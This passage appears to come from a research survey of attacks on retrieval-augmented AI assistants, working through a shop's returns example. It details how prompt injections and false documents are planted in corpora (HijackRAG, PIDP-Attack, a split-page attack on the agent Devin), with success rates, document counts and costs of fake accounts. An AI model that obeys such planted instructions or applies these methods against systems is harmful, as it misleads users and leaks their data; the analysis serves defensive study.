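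The team then had four sellers compete and varied how many of them attacked. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each got more recommendations by attacking than by staying honest, whatever the others did, but when attacks spread, every seller did worse than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which the team used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. Sellers can therefore lose recommendations that no competitor gains, which can't happen with retrieval slots.

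The main experiments by Nestaas and colleagues tested how sellers' pages compete after retrieval, not how they compete for slots. The researchers assumed that the attacker's page was already among the search results, and they told the search engine to look on their own website, which kept the malicious pages out of ordinary searches. They also ran some tests with more general queries. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines (2026)*, a critical survey, notes that the experiments don't establish what would happen on the open web once everyone had adjusted. The experiments also don't describe today's products. The researchers reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections.

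### When restraint pays

Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason to hold back that doesn't exist in a single contest, because an attack today may provoke attacks later. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two sellers of interchangeable products. The market is worth 1 in each period. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If both sellers attack successfully, the search engine's answers get worse, users leave and the market shrinks to $\beta < 1$.

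A seller's payoff in one period depends on both sellers' choices:

- If neither attacks, each gets half the market, $R=\tfrac12$.
- If only this seller attacks, it takes the whole market when the attack succeeds and half when it fails, so $T=\tfrac12+\tfrac p2-c$.
- If only the other seller attacks, this one keeps half the market when the attack fails and gets nothing otherwise, so $S=\tfrac12(1-p)$.
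- If both attack, each can expect $Q=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-\beta)p^2-c$.

The model is a prisoner's dilemma when $T>R>Q>S$. Now suppose that each seller holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Sellers also value future income less than present income. A payoff one period from now is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff today, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Permanent restraint is worth $R/(1-\delta)$, while attacking now is worth $T+\delta Q/(1-\delta)$. Restraint is at least as good when

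$$\delta\ge\delta^*=\frac{T-R}{T-Q}=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}.$$

A higher cost of attack lowers the threshold $\delta^*$, which makes restraint easier to sustain. A smaller $\beta$ has the same effect, because mutual attacks then do more damage to the sellers themselves.

The effect of the success rate is less obvious. Suppose an attack costs 5% of the market, so $c=0.05$, and that $\beta=0.4$.

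| Chance that an attack succeeds, $p$ | Immediate gain from attacking, $T-R$ | Loss in each later period, $R-Q$ | Patience needed for restraint, $\delta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.565 |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.158 | 0.613 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.293 | 0.577 |

Sellers with $\delta=0.6$ would hold back when attacks succeed 90% of the time, because a permanent war between two effective attackers would ruin the market. They would attack if a defence cut the success rate to 60%, but hold back again at 30%. A partial defence can make attacks more attractive, although in this example only for sellers with $\delta$ in a narrow range.

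Hu also describes a "futile defense region". If sellers can choose how strong an attack to build, the most profitable strength may be well below the maximum. For sellers with $\delta=0.6$ and the same fixed cost, the most profitable success rate is about 56%, which a defence that capped success at 80% would still allow. If weak attacks cost almost nothing, they can remain worthwhile even at very low success rates.

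The model makes restraint look easier than it is because it assumes that each seller sees whether the other attacked. A real seller sees its own traffic and the search engine's answers, and may not be able to tell a competitor's attack from an ordinary change in ranking. Hu acknowledges this and argues that such uncertainty would make restraint harder. The cost estimates also leave open how likely restraint is, since they range from about 0.015% of a period's market value, which is nearly free, to 45%, which few sellers would consider paying.

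One of the paper's suggestions is to design search engines so that mutual attacks severely degrade the output, which would give sellers more to lose. This would be risky for users, who would get the degraded answers if the threat failed to deter sellers.

### When every site optimises its pages

Most website owners who want to appear in AI answers rewrite their pages rather than hide instructions in them, hoping a language model will cite them more prominently. This rewriting is often called generative engine optimisation. Their competition is much milder than the attackers', but the same question applies of whether a method that works for one page still works when everyone uses it.

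*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewriting on more than 1,900 queries about products, news and other subjects. The methods included making the text more fluent, more authoritative or simpler. Only three of 54 method-subject combinations produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best rewriting method moved a retail product up an average of 0.36 places in the citation order. Putting the product's original description first in the model's context moved it up 2.77 places, so, as in PoisonArena, what happens before the model reads the text can matter more than the text itself.

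The researchers then raised the share of pages using the two best methods from 10% to 100%. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero at 100%. It has to be about zero at that point, because one page can move up in a ranking only if another moves down. The decline at partial adoption is more useful to know about, since a seller usually doesn't know how many competitors are doing the same thing.

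*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measured visibility by how many words of the answer drew on a page and how early they appeared. Improving the fluency of a single page raised its score from 17.99 to 20.80 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. This gain doesn't necessarily conflict with the less encouraging C-SEO Bench results, because a page can get more words in an answer without moving up the order of citations. As the share of optimised competitors rose from 0% to 80%, the scores of all the existing methods fell. Pages that relied on a single strategy ended up less visible than an unoptimised page had been when nobody was optimising. A method that took competitors' pages into account kept an advantage over the others.

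*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* concludes that tests with a single optimised page can't predict the outcome once a method has spread, and recommends testing at several levels of adoption. The results so far support that advice, but they don't show that attacks will die out in the same way, because Puerto and colleagues excluded malicious methods. In the experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, a seller did better by attacking even after its competitors had started.

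### What the customer is told

Users don't necessarily get more correct answers when each attacker's success rate falls. PoisonArena's two-attacker results on Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the reader, give some idea of the attackers' combined effect.

| Attackers | ASR of the first | ASR of the second | Slots held by the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) and GASLITE | 0.05% | 87.0% | 5.00 of 5 |
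| PoisonedRAG (white-box) and PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62.3% | 29.6% | 4.97 of 5 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) and AdvDecoding | 57.1% | 29.7% | 4.98 of 5 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) and AdvDecoding | 34.0% | 39.3% | 4.98 of 5 |

In every pairing, honest passages held almost no slots. They had also held few when most of these methods were used alone, and adding a second attacker did not help them regain slots.

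The combined rate of false answers is harder to determine because Chen and colleagues count an answer that names both attackers' claims as a success for each. The share of questions with at least one planted answer lies between the larger of the two attackers' success rates and their sum. For black-box PoisonedRAG and AdvDecoding, that is between 39.3% and 73.3%, compared with 73.8% for PoisonedRAG alone, so competition between them may have prevented some false answers or hardly any. Competition against GASLITE made no difference.

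When evenly matched attackers contradict each other, the reader may detect the conflict and decline to answer, or answer from its training instead. Its training could help with a well-known fact, but not with the shop's return period, which none of the five passages gives correctly. A buyer with a faulty product may not try to return it if the competing shop wins, or may wait two months and miss the deadline if the customer with the old shoes wins.

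## What does each attack require of the attacker?

The customer with the old shoes needed a forum account and a reasonable guess at what other buyers would ask. Some attacks require less, and others much more. The table lists the minimum each kind of attack needs to work, though many experiments gave their attackers more.

| Attack | Access to the query | Write access to the corpus | Number of documents | Foreknowledge of the question | Access to retriever or reader | How long the effect lasts |
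|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Yes | No | None | None | Ordinary use of the system | One session, unless the system stores it |
| Indirect injection | No | Yes, or a way to send the user something to open | 1 | The likely question, unless the user opens the text directly | None, but seeing embeddings helps | Until somebody removes the text or other passages outrank it |
| Single-document poisoning | No | Yes | 1 per question or topic | The question or topic | None | Until somebody removes the text or other passages outrank it |
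| Coordinated retrieval | No | Yes | From 2 to about $k$ per question | The question | None for repeated claims, trial runs on the reader for split instructions | Until the retriever returns too few of the documents |
| Poisoning against rivals | No | Yes | 1 or more, depending on the rivals | The disputed question or issue | None, but tuning to the retriever can decide the contest | Until somebody removes the text or a rival outranks it |

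### Changing the question

Anyone who uses the shop's assistant controls their own question, so direct injection needs no special access. Changing other customers' questions is much harder. *PIDP-Attack* adds text to the end of every query, which under its threat model the attacker could do through a compromised plugin, a proxy server or other software that passes requests along. The attacker also plants passages, usually as many as there are retrieval slots.

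In return, the attacker doesn't have to know what anybody will ask, because the added text contains the attacker's own question and the planted passages answer that question instead of the customer's. The full attack succeeded 98% of the time on average, compared with 46% when the attacker changed only the query.

This assumes a lot of access. Someone who controls the software that carries customers' questions can probably read them, and may be able to rewrite the answers on the way back without planting anything. The combined attack makes more sense when the compromised software can alter requests but not responses.

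### Ways into the corpus

The other four attacks require the attacker to get text to the system. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add documents but can't read or delete existing ones, which Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call insert-only access in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*. *ToxicRAG* makes a similar assumption and leaves open whether any particular system grants such access. Its success rates, like those of most poisoning papers, apply only where the attacker has this access.

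Anyone can publish a web page by paying for a domain name and hosting, or by using a free hosting service. The page must also rank well enough in a web search for the assistant to fetch it, which may take far more time and money than publishing it.

Editing a public wiki is usually free, but other editors may undo the change. A false edit that lasts an hour can still reach the corpus if the system copies the page during that hour. An internal company wiki requires a login, although *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that anyone who can edit a shared wiki page already has the write access its attack needs.

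Email is probably the easiest way to reach a particular person. The attacker needs an address and a message that gets past the spam filter. If the victim's assistant searches the whole mailbox, the message becomes part of the corpus without anyone approving it. But each message reaches only the mailboxes it was sent to, so attacking many people takes many messages.

To submit a support ticket, an attacker may need a customer account or an order number, and the ticket can work only if the company lets its assistant search old tickets. Shared drives are harder for outsiders to reach because the attacker needs a job at the company, a stolen password or an invitation to a shared folder. But documents planted there may look like official records, and there may be few other documents on the same internal subjects.

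None of the studies discussed here estimates what these channels cost to use. The nearest thing to a market price is for fake accounts, which attackers could use on forums and other public platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports what vendors charge to verify a fake account with a code sent to a phone. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

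These prices cover more than 500 large online platforms. A small shop's forum may require only an email address, so an account there could be free.

### How long a planted text lasts

The effect of a direct injection normally ends with the session. Tran and colleagues describe an exception called MINJA, in which the attacker gets malicious records into an agent's long-term memory just by sending it queries. The agent may retrieve those records in later tasks. If several users share that memory, the attacker has in effect gained write access to a corpus.

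A planted document can keep affecting answers until somebody removes it from the index, even if the original is gone. If a moderator deletes the customer's forum post on Monday but the assistant searches a copy of the forum made on Sunday, the assistant can keep telling people "365 days" until that copy is updated.

An attack can also stop working even if nobody notices it. The shop may publish better pages about returns, or a rival may plant passages that rank higher. A new embedding model would probably disable many texts that rely on a string tuned to the old one, since such strings often failed on other models in tests by Chang and colleagues. The change would have less effect on a plain false sentence about returns.

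Xu and colleagues treat persistence across queries and sessions as a feature of corpus poisoning and recommend testing for it. Most of the experiments described so far used fixed collections with no moderators, so there is little evidence on how long a typical planted text survives.

### Known questions and future ones

An attacker with a known target chooses the questions before planting anything, as the customer did with "How long do I have to return a product?" An attacker with an unknown target wants to influence a range of related future questions, such as everything customers will ask about one brand of running shoe.

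Xu and colleagues put 33 of the 64 attack papers in their survey in the first group and 31 in the second, which covers unknown targets. Six of those 31 are about data extraction rather than changing answers. In data extraction, the attacker sends many queries to recover as much of a private corpus as possible and need not plant anything. Without the survey's 16 papers on private data, 25 of the remaining 48 concern unknown targets, which is still about half.

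A tester can check an attack on a known question by asking that question and reading the answer. To test an attack on a family of questions, the tester needs a sample from that family that the attacker didn't use when writing the documents, and measures the share of the sample that the attack affects.

An attacker can often predict common questions. Thousands of customers ask about returns, and the shop's own list of common questions may give the usual wording. *InceptionRAG*, which appeared in September 2026, still assumes that the attacker chooses the target questions, which is reasonable for popular subjects but less so for unusual ones. The question about engraved gifts is easier to attack, but an attacker is less likely to think of it, and few customers will ask it.

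### How many documents?

Filling all $k$ slots for one question takes about $k$ documents, however large the corpus is. In Pathak and Sharma's experiments, each extra document took one more slot, up to all ten. With all ten filled, the reader repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

This works only if the planted documents score highly enough. To take all five slots in the shop's case, the attacker needs five documents that each score above 0.82, the score of the best honest passage, rather than just above the entry bar of 0.71. Fifty forum posts scoring 0.80 would still leave that passage in first place.

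For more than one question, let $n$ be the number of questions, $d$ the number of planted documents wanted in the context for each, and $r$ the number of questions for which each document ranks. The attacker then needs about

$$N\approx\frac{n\,d}{r}$$

documents. For 1,000 unrelated questions at five documents each, with every document useful for only one question, $N=5{,}000$. That is about 0.2% of the 2.68 million passages in the Natural Questions collection, but 5% of a shop's corpus of 100,000. A sudden increase of 5% would be hard to miss. An attack that needs only one document per question, such as CorruptRAG, would bring the total down to 1,000.

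An attacker needs even fewer texts per question when each text ranks for many questions. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) grouped similar questions and tuned one text for each group. They report success on more than 90% of target questions, in sets of 500 to 2,000, after adding 100 texts to collections of millions. For the largest set, that is one text for every 20 questions.

The saving depends on the attacker having white-box access to the retriever and using every text for the same aim, such as making the assistant give out a malicious link or refuse to answer. An attack on 2,000 questions can use one such aim throughout, but it can't use the same false fact for every question. For example, "365 days" is a plausible answer to a question about returns but not to one about shoe sizes, so an attacker who wants 1,000 different false answers still has to supply 1,000 different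 claims.

### What $0.21 pays for

Chang and colleagues estimate that tuning one text to one question costs $0.21 with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and up to $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. This covers up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model. With open models, the attacker can use a graphics processor instead of paying for requests. On one high-end processor, tuning took 1.6 minutes per text for Contriever and 7.6 minutes for a newer model.

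At those prices, the search costs of the attacks above would be as follows.

| Plan | Texts to tune | At $0.21 each | At $0.76 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one document | 1 | $0.21 | $0.76 |
| One question, five documents | 5 | $1.05 | $3.80 |
| 1,000 questions, one document each | 1,000 | $210 | $760 |
| 1,000 questions, five documents each | 5,000 | $1,050 | $3,800 |

The figure in the last row may be too high, because five documents aimed at the same question might reuse the same string. That repetition would make the documents easier to find, however.

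An attacker planting false evidence may not need to spend even $0.21. With one false document per question on Natural Questions, Chang and colleagues' method succeeded 58% of the time, as did PoisonedRAG's method of copying the question into the document. The search matters more when the document carries an arbitrary instruction.

The larger problem is that the figure leaves out writing the documents, getting them into the corpus, opening accounts and replacing posts that moderators delete. It also assumes that the attacker has picked the right question and embedding model. Even then, spending that amount only makes the documents more likely to be retrieved.

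Accounts could cost more than the search. If each of the 5,000 documents came from its own account, verification would cost $1,300 at the US average of $0.26 each. If only 21% of attempts worked and the attacker paid for every attempt, it would cost about $6,200. These estimates are rough because prices differ between platforms and the 21% comes from a single provider. They suggest that money isn't the main obstacle to attacking one question, while attacking 1,000 questions also takes a lot of organisation.

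### Which assumptions are realistic?

White-box access to the retriever is plausible in principle because many embedding models are public, as Geng and colleagues argue, but the attacker still has to know which model the target system uses. Attackers often don't need this access. In one of Pathak and Sharma's tests, the planted documents filled all ten retrieval slots, although they were ordinary text that anyone could write without knowing the model, containing the question's own terms and a false claim. White-box access matters most to attackers who want one text to rank for many questions.

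An attacker's access to the reader depends on who can use the system. Anyone can ask a public shopping assistant a question and see whether a planted post has changed the answer, so repeated trials are realistic. An outsider who emails an employee usually can't see what the employee's private assistant does with the message. *ToxicRAG* fits the private case better because it assumes no access to the victim's model and builds its documents with a substitute model.

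Many attacks also assume that nobody checks where a document came from. *PIDP-Attack* acknowledges that its attack works best when a system doesn't verify the source of new documents, and Pathak and Sharma also assume no such check. This assumption is believable for a system that copies web pages or forum posts in bulk, but much less so for a folder that only the shop's legal team can edit.

Systems that mix the two are more at risk than one would expect from the locked folder alone. *TriShieldRAG* notes that FAISS, a widely used library for searching embeddings, does not record who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding software has to do that. The shop knows which account wrote each forum post, but this helps only if it stores that information with the passage and uses it when the assistant answers.

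For coordinated retrieval, Pathak and Sharma suggest that an attacker could add documents gradually from different accounts so that they don't look like one campaign. A handful of verified accounts is easy to buy at the Cambridge prices, but passing a phone check doesn't necessarily make an account untraceable. Some platforms block an internet address after a failed registration, and many recognise the cheap virtual phone numbers that vendors use.

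An attacker could therefore realistically control five unlinked accounts on a large platform, but probably not 5,000. On a quiet shop forum, even three could look linked if they all join in the same week and write about a 365-day return period.

PoisonArena doesn't allow attackers to change or delete existing documents. That rule is sensible for a forum, where the competing shop can't edit the customer's posts. On a wiki, the shop can edit other people's text, and deleting a rival's text may be easier than outranking it. A forum may also let the shop report the customer's posts to a moderator, which is free and requires no knowledge of the retriever.

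## Where do the categories overlap, and how have others drawn them?

A single attack can fit several of the four categories because each describes a different aspect of it. Corpus poisoning refers to how the text got into the corpus, and prompt injection to what it does to the model. Coordinated retrieval refers to how many documents the attack depends on, and competing attackers to who else is attacking. Suppose a forum post falsely gives the shop's returns period as 365 days and includes an instruction for the assistant to leave out any other period it finds. The post is corpus poisoning because somebody planted it for the retriever to return, and it is also an indirect prompt injection because it contains that instruction.

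### Four questions to ask about an attack

1. Does the attacker's text give the model an order, or does it mislead the model about the facts?
2. Does the text enter through the user's query or prompt, or through outside content such as the corpus?
3. Does the attack depend on the system retrieving two or more of the attacker's documents for the same query or task?
4. Is another attacker pursuing a conflicting aim on the same query?

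An attack that gives the model an order is a prompt injection, and the answer to question 2 determines whether it is direct or indirect. Planting text in the corpus is corpus poisoning, whether the text gives an order or states a falsehood. The attack also involves coordinated retrieval if the answer to question 3 is yes, and competing attackers if the answer to question 4 is yes.

Some texts are hard to place on question 1, and it helps to imagine a reader model that uses retrieved text as evidence but never follows instructions in it. The forum post could still lead that model to give the period as 365 days, but could no longer make it leave out the answer in the other passages, so the post acts as both evidence and instruction. For question 3, a tester can remove the attacker's documents one at a time. If a single document works nearly as well alone, the attack doesn't depend on coordination,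 even if the attacker planted five.

The table applies the questions to six attacks. One of them, HijackRAG, plants instructions in the corpus (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *HIJACKRAG*, 2024).

| Attack | Orders or misleads? | Enters through | Needs several documents? | Rivals? | Names that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking (Perez and Ribeiro) | Orders | Query | No | No | Direct injection |
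| PoisonedRAG | Misleads | Corpus | No, but more help | No | Corpus poisoning |
| HijackRAG | Orders | Corpus | Probably not | No | Indirect injection, corpus poisoning |
| PIDP-Attack | Both | Query and corpus | No, but more help | No | Direct injection, corpus poisoning |
| *InceptionRAG* | Misleads | Corpus | Yes | No | Corpus poisoning, coordinated retrieval |
| GASLITE in PoisonArena | Misleads | Corpus | No | Yes | Corpus poisoning, competing attackers |

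The answer to question 4 can change without any change to the attacker's documents. GASLITE run alone would get a no.

None of the four categories covers GGPP, which adds a short string to a user's query so that the retriever returns false documents. The string contains no instruction for the language model. *PIDP-Attack* calls GGPP a prompt injection, while Xu and colleagues classify it as manipulation of retrieval. The second label fits better, because the string acts on the retriever and the false documents mislead the model.

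### HijackRAG: an order in the corpus

Zhang, Li and colleagues build each planted text from three parts: a passage that repeats or resembles the target question, a passage that draws the model's attention away from that question, and the attacker's instruction. They took the distracting passage from prompts submitted to a public prompt-hacking competition. In the experiments, the instruction was to print a fixed phrase unrelated to the question.

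They targeted 100 questions from each of three datasets, planted five texts per question and retrieved five passages. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B as the reader and an attacker who has no access to the retriever's parameters. The share of slots is calculated from the paper's retrieval scores, assuming every version also used five texts.

| Planted text | Slots held | ASR, Natural Questions | ASR, HotpotQA | ASR, MS MARCO |
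|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction and order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Question and order | 98–100% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Ordinary injection that mentions the question | 90–100% | 60% | 31% | 61% |
| All three parts | 98–100% | 91% | 97% | 90% |

HijackRAG uses corpus poisoning to get its text retrieved and prompt injection to control the reader's response, and it needs both to work. Without the question, the retriever never returned the text. Removing the distraction didn't change how often the retriever returned the text, but the reader then seldom followed its instructions. The paper presents HijackRAG mainly as an attack on retrieval, but its advantage over ordinary injection came almost entirely after retrieval, since ordinary injection already filled at least 90% of the retrieval slots.

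The two jobs can also interfere with each other. When the attacker could see the retriever's parameters and tune the text to them, the attack's success rate fell to between 80% and 84%. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the tuning made the text read less naturally.

The paper names Contriever as its default retriever, but the headline figures match its separate results for Contriever-ms, a version trained further on MS MARCO. With Contriever itself, success rates were still high, at 85%, 81% and 73%.

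The attack also worked when planted texts filled only half the context. With ten slots instead of five, all five planted texts still got in, and success ranged from 69% to 88% across three readers and three datasets. Nobody tested the attack with only one planted text, so the "probably not" in the classification table is an inference from each text containing the complete instruction. The readers were small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would treat the same instruction.

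### PIDP-Attack: two ways in at once

In *PIDP-Attack* (March 2026), the attacker both alters the query and plants passages. If $S$ is the attacker's own question and $\delta_S$ the suffix added to a user's query $q$, the system receives

$$q'=q\,\Vert\,\delta_S .$$

The suffix contains $S$ and an instruction to answer it. Each passage in the planted set $\Gamma$ opens with $S$ and then supports a false answer. The retriever now returns $R_k(q';\,C\cup\Gamma)$ instead of $R_k(q;\,C)$. Including $S$ in the suffix moves the query's embedding closer to the planted passages. The suffix also affects the reader, because it specifies which question to answer.

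If $S$ were the question about returns, a customer who asked about shoe sizes would get the answer "365 days". That counts as a success because any response containing the false answer does. A real customer would probably notice that the reply had nothing to do with shoe sizes, so the high success rates don't mean users would be deceived.

Planting more passages raised the attack's success rate on some datasets. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two passages were enough to push it above 95% with Llama 3 and Qwen models. On MS MARCO, it rose from about 30% with one passage to more than 90% with five. This is reinforcement, because each passage supports the false answer by itself.

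The paper compares its attack with several others. The selection below shows the access that each attack had in the experiments.

| Attack | Changes the query | Plants passages | Needs the user's question in advance | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDP-Attack | Yes | Yes | No | 98.1% |
| PR-Attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | No | Yes | Yes | 92.0% |
| GGPP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82.9% |
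| Query part of PIDP-Attack alone | Yes | No | No | 45.8% |
| GCG, another attack through the query | Yes | No | No | 3.1% |

The comparison with PoisonedRAG is uneven because PoisonedRAG's attacker can't change the query. An attacker with more access ought to do better, so PIDP-Attack's gain of about six points doesn't show that its technique is better. PR-Attack and GGPP are closer matches. PIDP-Attack beat PR-Attack by less than one point, although PR-Attack also requires access to the models' parameters. The detailed results leave out PR-Attack, so it isn't clear that the two ran under the same conditions. GGPP did worse than PoisonedRAG, so extra access doesn't guarantee better results.

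The 45.8% comes from a looser test, which counted an answer as a success if it contained either the false answer or just an important word from $S$. It also averages three models, while the 98.1% averages eight. Under the strict test, the query part alone would often have scored close to zero, so the gap between 45.8% and 98.1% understates how much the planted passages contribute.

PIDP-Attack also had an easier target in one respect. It used one fixed question and false answer for each of the three datasets, whereas PoisonedRAG had to produce a different false answer for each user's question. If those three pairs happened to be easy, PIDP-Attack's average success rate would be too high. The PIDP-Attack paper acknowledges that its main results omit some models on which the attack did worse than PoisonedRAG. The success rates also don't measure the attack's real advantage, which is that the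 attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

### One attack, three labels

Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the first point in the pipeline at which the attacker acts. Their 64 attack papers divide as follows.

| Where the attack begins | Papers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning before retrieval | 42 |
| Manipulation of retrieval | 5 |
| Exploitation of retrieved context | 1 |
| Extraction of private knowledge | 16 |

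Only one of the 64 papers is listed under retrieved context, the work by Greshake and colleagues that introduced indirect injection. This low count follows from the sorting rule and doesn't show that injection through retrieved text is rare. Xu and colleagues sort papers by what the attacker acts on first, so a paper in which the attacker plants an instruction in the corpus counts as poisoning. They name five poisoning papers that also exploit the retrieved context, and they also classify HijackRAG as poisoning. They exclude attacks confined to the user's prompt.

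Their scheme classifies PIDP-Attack as poisoning, with manipulation of retrieval as a secondary label. These labels cover the suffix's effect on the retriever but not its instruction to the language model.

Tran and colleagues instead classify attacks first by whether the attacker wants to harm accuracy, fairness or privacy, and then by what a planted document does. The attack is corpus poisoning if the document serves as misleading evidence, a backdoor if a trigger in the query or prompt activates the document, and prompt injection if the document contains instructions.

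Phantom is an attack whose planted text takes effect only when a query contains certain trigger words. Xu and colleagues call it knowledge poisoning because the attacker begins by planting text, while Tran and colleagues call it a backdoor because it needs a trigger. By the four questions, it is corpus poisoning and also indirect injection, because the planted text carries commands. All three descriptions are accurate, but a reader who looked only at the headings could easily think the two surveys disagreed about how Phantom works, or count it twice when combining their lists.

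### Nine dimensions of injection

The four questions don't record Phantom's trigger, but the more detailed scheme in *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper, by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes indirect injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories.

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
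| Fragmentation | One input contains the whole attack, or several inputs each contain part |
| Visibility | The user can see the injected text, or can't |
| Interpretability | A person can understand it directly, or must decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It asks for the action outright, or only under a stated condition |
| Agent state | It leaves the agent's memory and settings alone, or tries to change them |
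| Topic | It is unrelated to the user's task, or related |
| Intended effect | It tries to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| Original task | It aims to disrupt the user's task, or to leave it intact |

Nine dimensions with two categories each give $2^9=512$ combinations, and the team wrote an example of each for an imaginary email assistant. Existing benchmarks cover the combinations unevenly. Together, nine of them had no test case for 13% of the possible pairings of categories from different dimensions. A defence can therefore do well on thousands of tests without being tested against, for instance, a hidden instruction that alters the agent's memory.

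The scheme classifies the injected text together with the user's task and the system's rules. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary, the sentence is part of the material to summarise, and obeying it is a mistake. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate request. Similarly, an email asking for confidential details about a planned share sale may be acceptable from a colleague but an attack from a stranger, so no filter could sort such cases correctly from the wording alone.

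Fragmentation is the dimension closest to coordinated retrieval. In a real case the paper classifies, one web page got the coding agent Devin to make its files available through a local server and then visit a second page. The second page got Devin to open that server to the internet and send out the address. Checking each page separately could miss the danger, because neither page describes the whole attack.

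Devin's case is coordinated retrieval under the definition used here, since both pages had to reach the agent during one task. But only the first page had to be found, because it sent the agent to the second, as a page can do with any agent that follows links. Split attacks are harder on the shop's forum, where every piece has to rank for the same question.

The two categories don't match exactly. Fragmentation requires the pieces to complement each other, so three forum posts repeating "365 days" wouldn't qualify. The main experiment in *Divide and Inject* wouldn't qualify either, because both fragments were in the same piece of content.

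The scheme also covers only instructions, and excludes those from the user. It can classify an injection that tells the assistant to report a total of $50 on a $500 invoice, but not a planted document that gives the total as $50. It also has no dimension for rival attackers. It is far more informative than the four questions for a developer testing an agent against injection, but a shop worried about false forum posts would need something else.

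### The public catalogues

Security teams are more likely to use a public catalogue than a research taxonomy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by type of method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation of this edition, Vassilev listed prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative AI. The distinction between those two follows the second of the four questions, which asks where the text enters the system.

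OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, misinformation seventh, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Going by these titles, the false post about 365 days could belong under any of the last three, depending on whether one focuses on the planted text, the wrong answer or the search system.

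The OWASP categories also overlap in practice. Invicti, a security company, points out that an injection stored in a RAG corpus affects every later interaction that reads from it. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, and according to the software company Respan, a risk moves to that list once the model has tools, memory and consequences beyond the application. The same planted instruction could therefore change lists when the shop lets its assistant send email.

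*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, separates tactics, which are what an attacker is trying to achieve, from techniques, which are ways of doing it. Staying in a system after a restart is a tactic, for example. One technique can serve several tactics, so an attack doesn't have to fit a single category.

MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers false information, injected instructions and false entries planted in data that a RAG system indexes. Tran and colleagues divide these between poisoning and injection. MITRE lists tampering with training data separately, as *Poison Training Data*, so "poisoning" alone is ambiguous. The shop can remove a planted forum post from its index without changing the model, but that wouldn't undo what a model had already learned from the post.

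Another distinction depends on how the system fetches the text. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes nearly the same attack as RAG Poisoning, but on content that an agent's tools retrieve. The customer's post belongs under RAG Poisoning if the shop's assistant searches a stored copy of the forum, and under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning if an agent uses a tool to read the live forum.

MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* complicates document counts. The attacker writes part of one document to look like a separate search result, so the reader model may treat the text as two sources that agree, even though the poison occupancy is 1. MITRE adds that nobody can delete the false document directly, because it exists only inside another one. By question 3 this isn't coordinated retrieval, since a single document is enough, but it can give the attacker some of the same benefit.

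The next table shows how five of these schemes would classify two planted forum posts. One post gives the period as 365 days, and the other tells the assistant to send customers to an outside website. The OWASP row is based on the titles of OWASP's entries.

| Scheme | Post with the false period | Post with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Poisoning before retrieval | Poisoning before retrieval, with context exploitation as a possible second label |
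| Tran and colleagues | Corpus poisoning | Prompt injection |
| Chang, Nikolić and colleagues | Outside the scheme | Indirect injection, with nine labels |
| OWASP (2026) | Data poisoning, misinformation, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | RAG Poisoning | RAG Poisoning, which includes planted injections |

### Is it all misplaced trust?

There is a good case for ignoring most of these distinctions, because every attack through the corpus works when somebody trusts retrieved text more than its source deserves. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* entry describes the attacker as abusing the user's trust in the system, whether or not the planted content includes an injection. The customer with the forum account can put a falsehood and an instruction in the same post. If the shop kept forum posts out of the assistant's corpus, it would stop both, along with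 arguments split across posts and contests between rivals on the forum. Fine categories can also hide relevant attacks, since a developer who reads only the injection section of a survey may never learn about HijackRAG.

But the shop places two kinds of trust in retrieved text, and it can afford to withdraw only one of them. The assistant loses almost nothing if it never obeys a forum post. If it never believes a retrieved passage, there is no reason to retrieve anything. A rule against orders can therefore be strict, while a defence against false evidence has to decide which passages to believe. Xu and colleagues make a related point when they write that detecting injections doesn't by itself prevent corpus poisoning. (Even the strict rule has exceptions, such as the user who wants an agent to carry out a document's instructions.)

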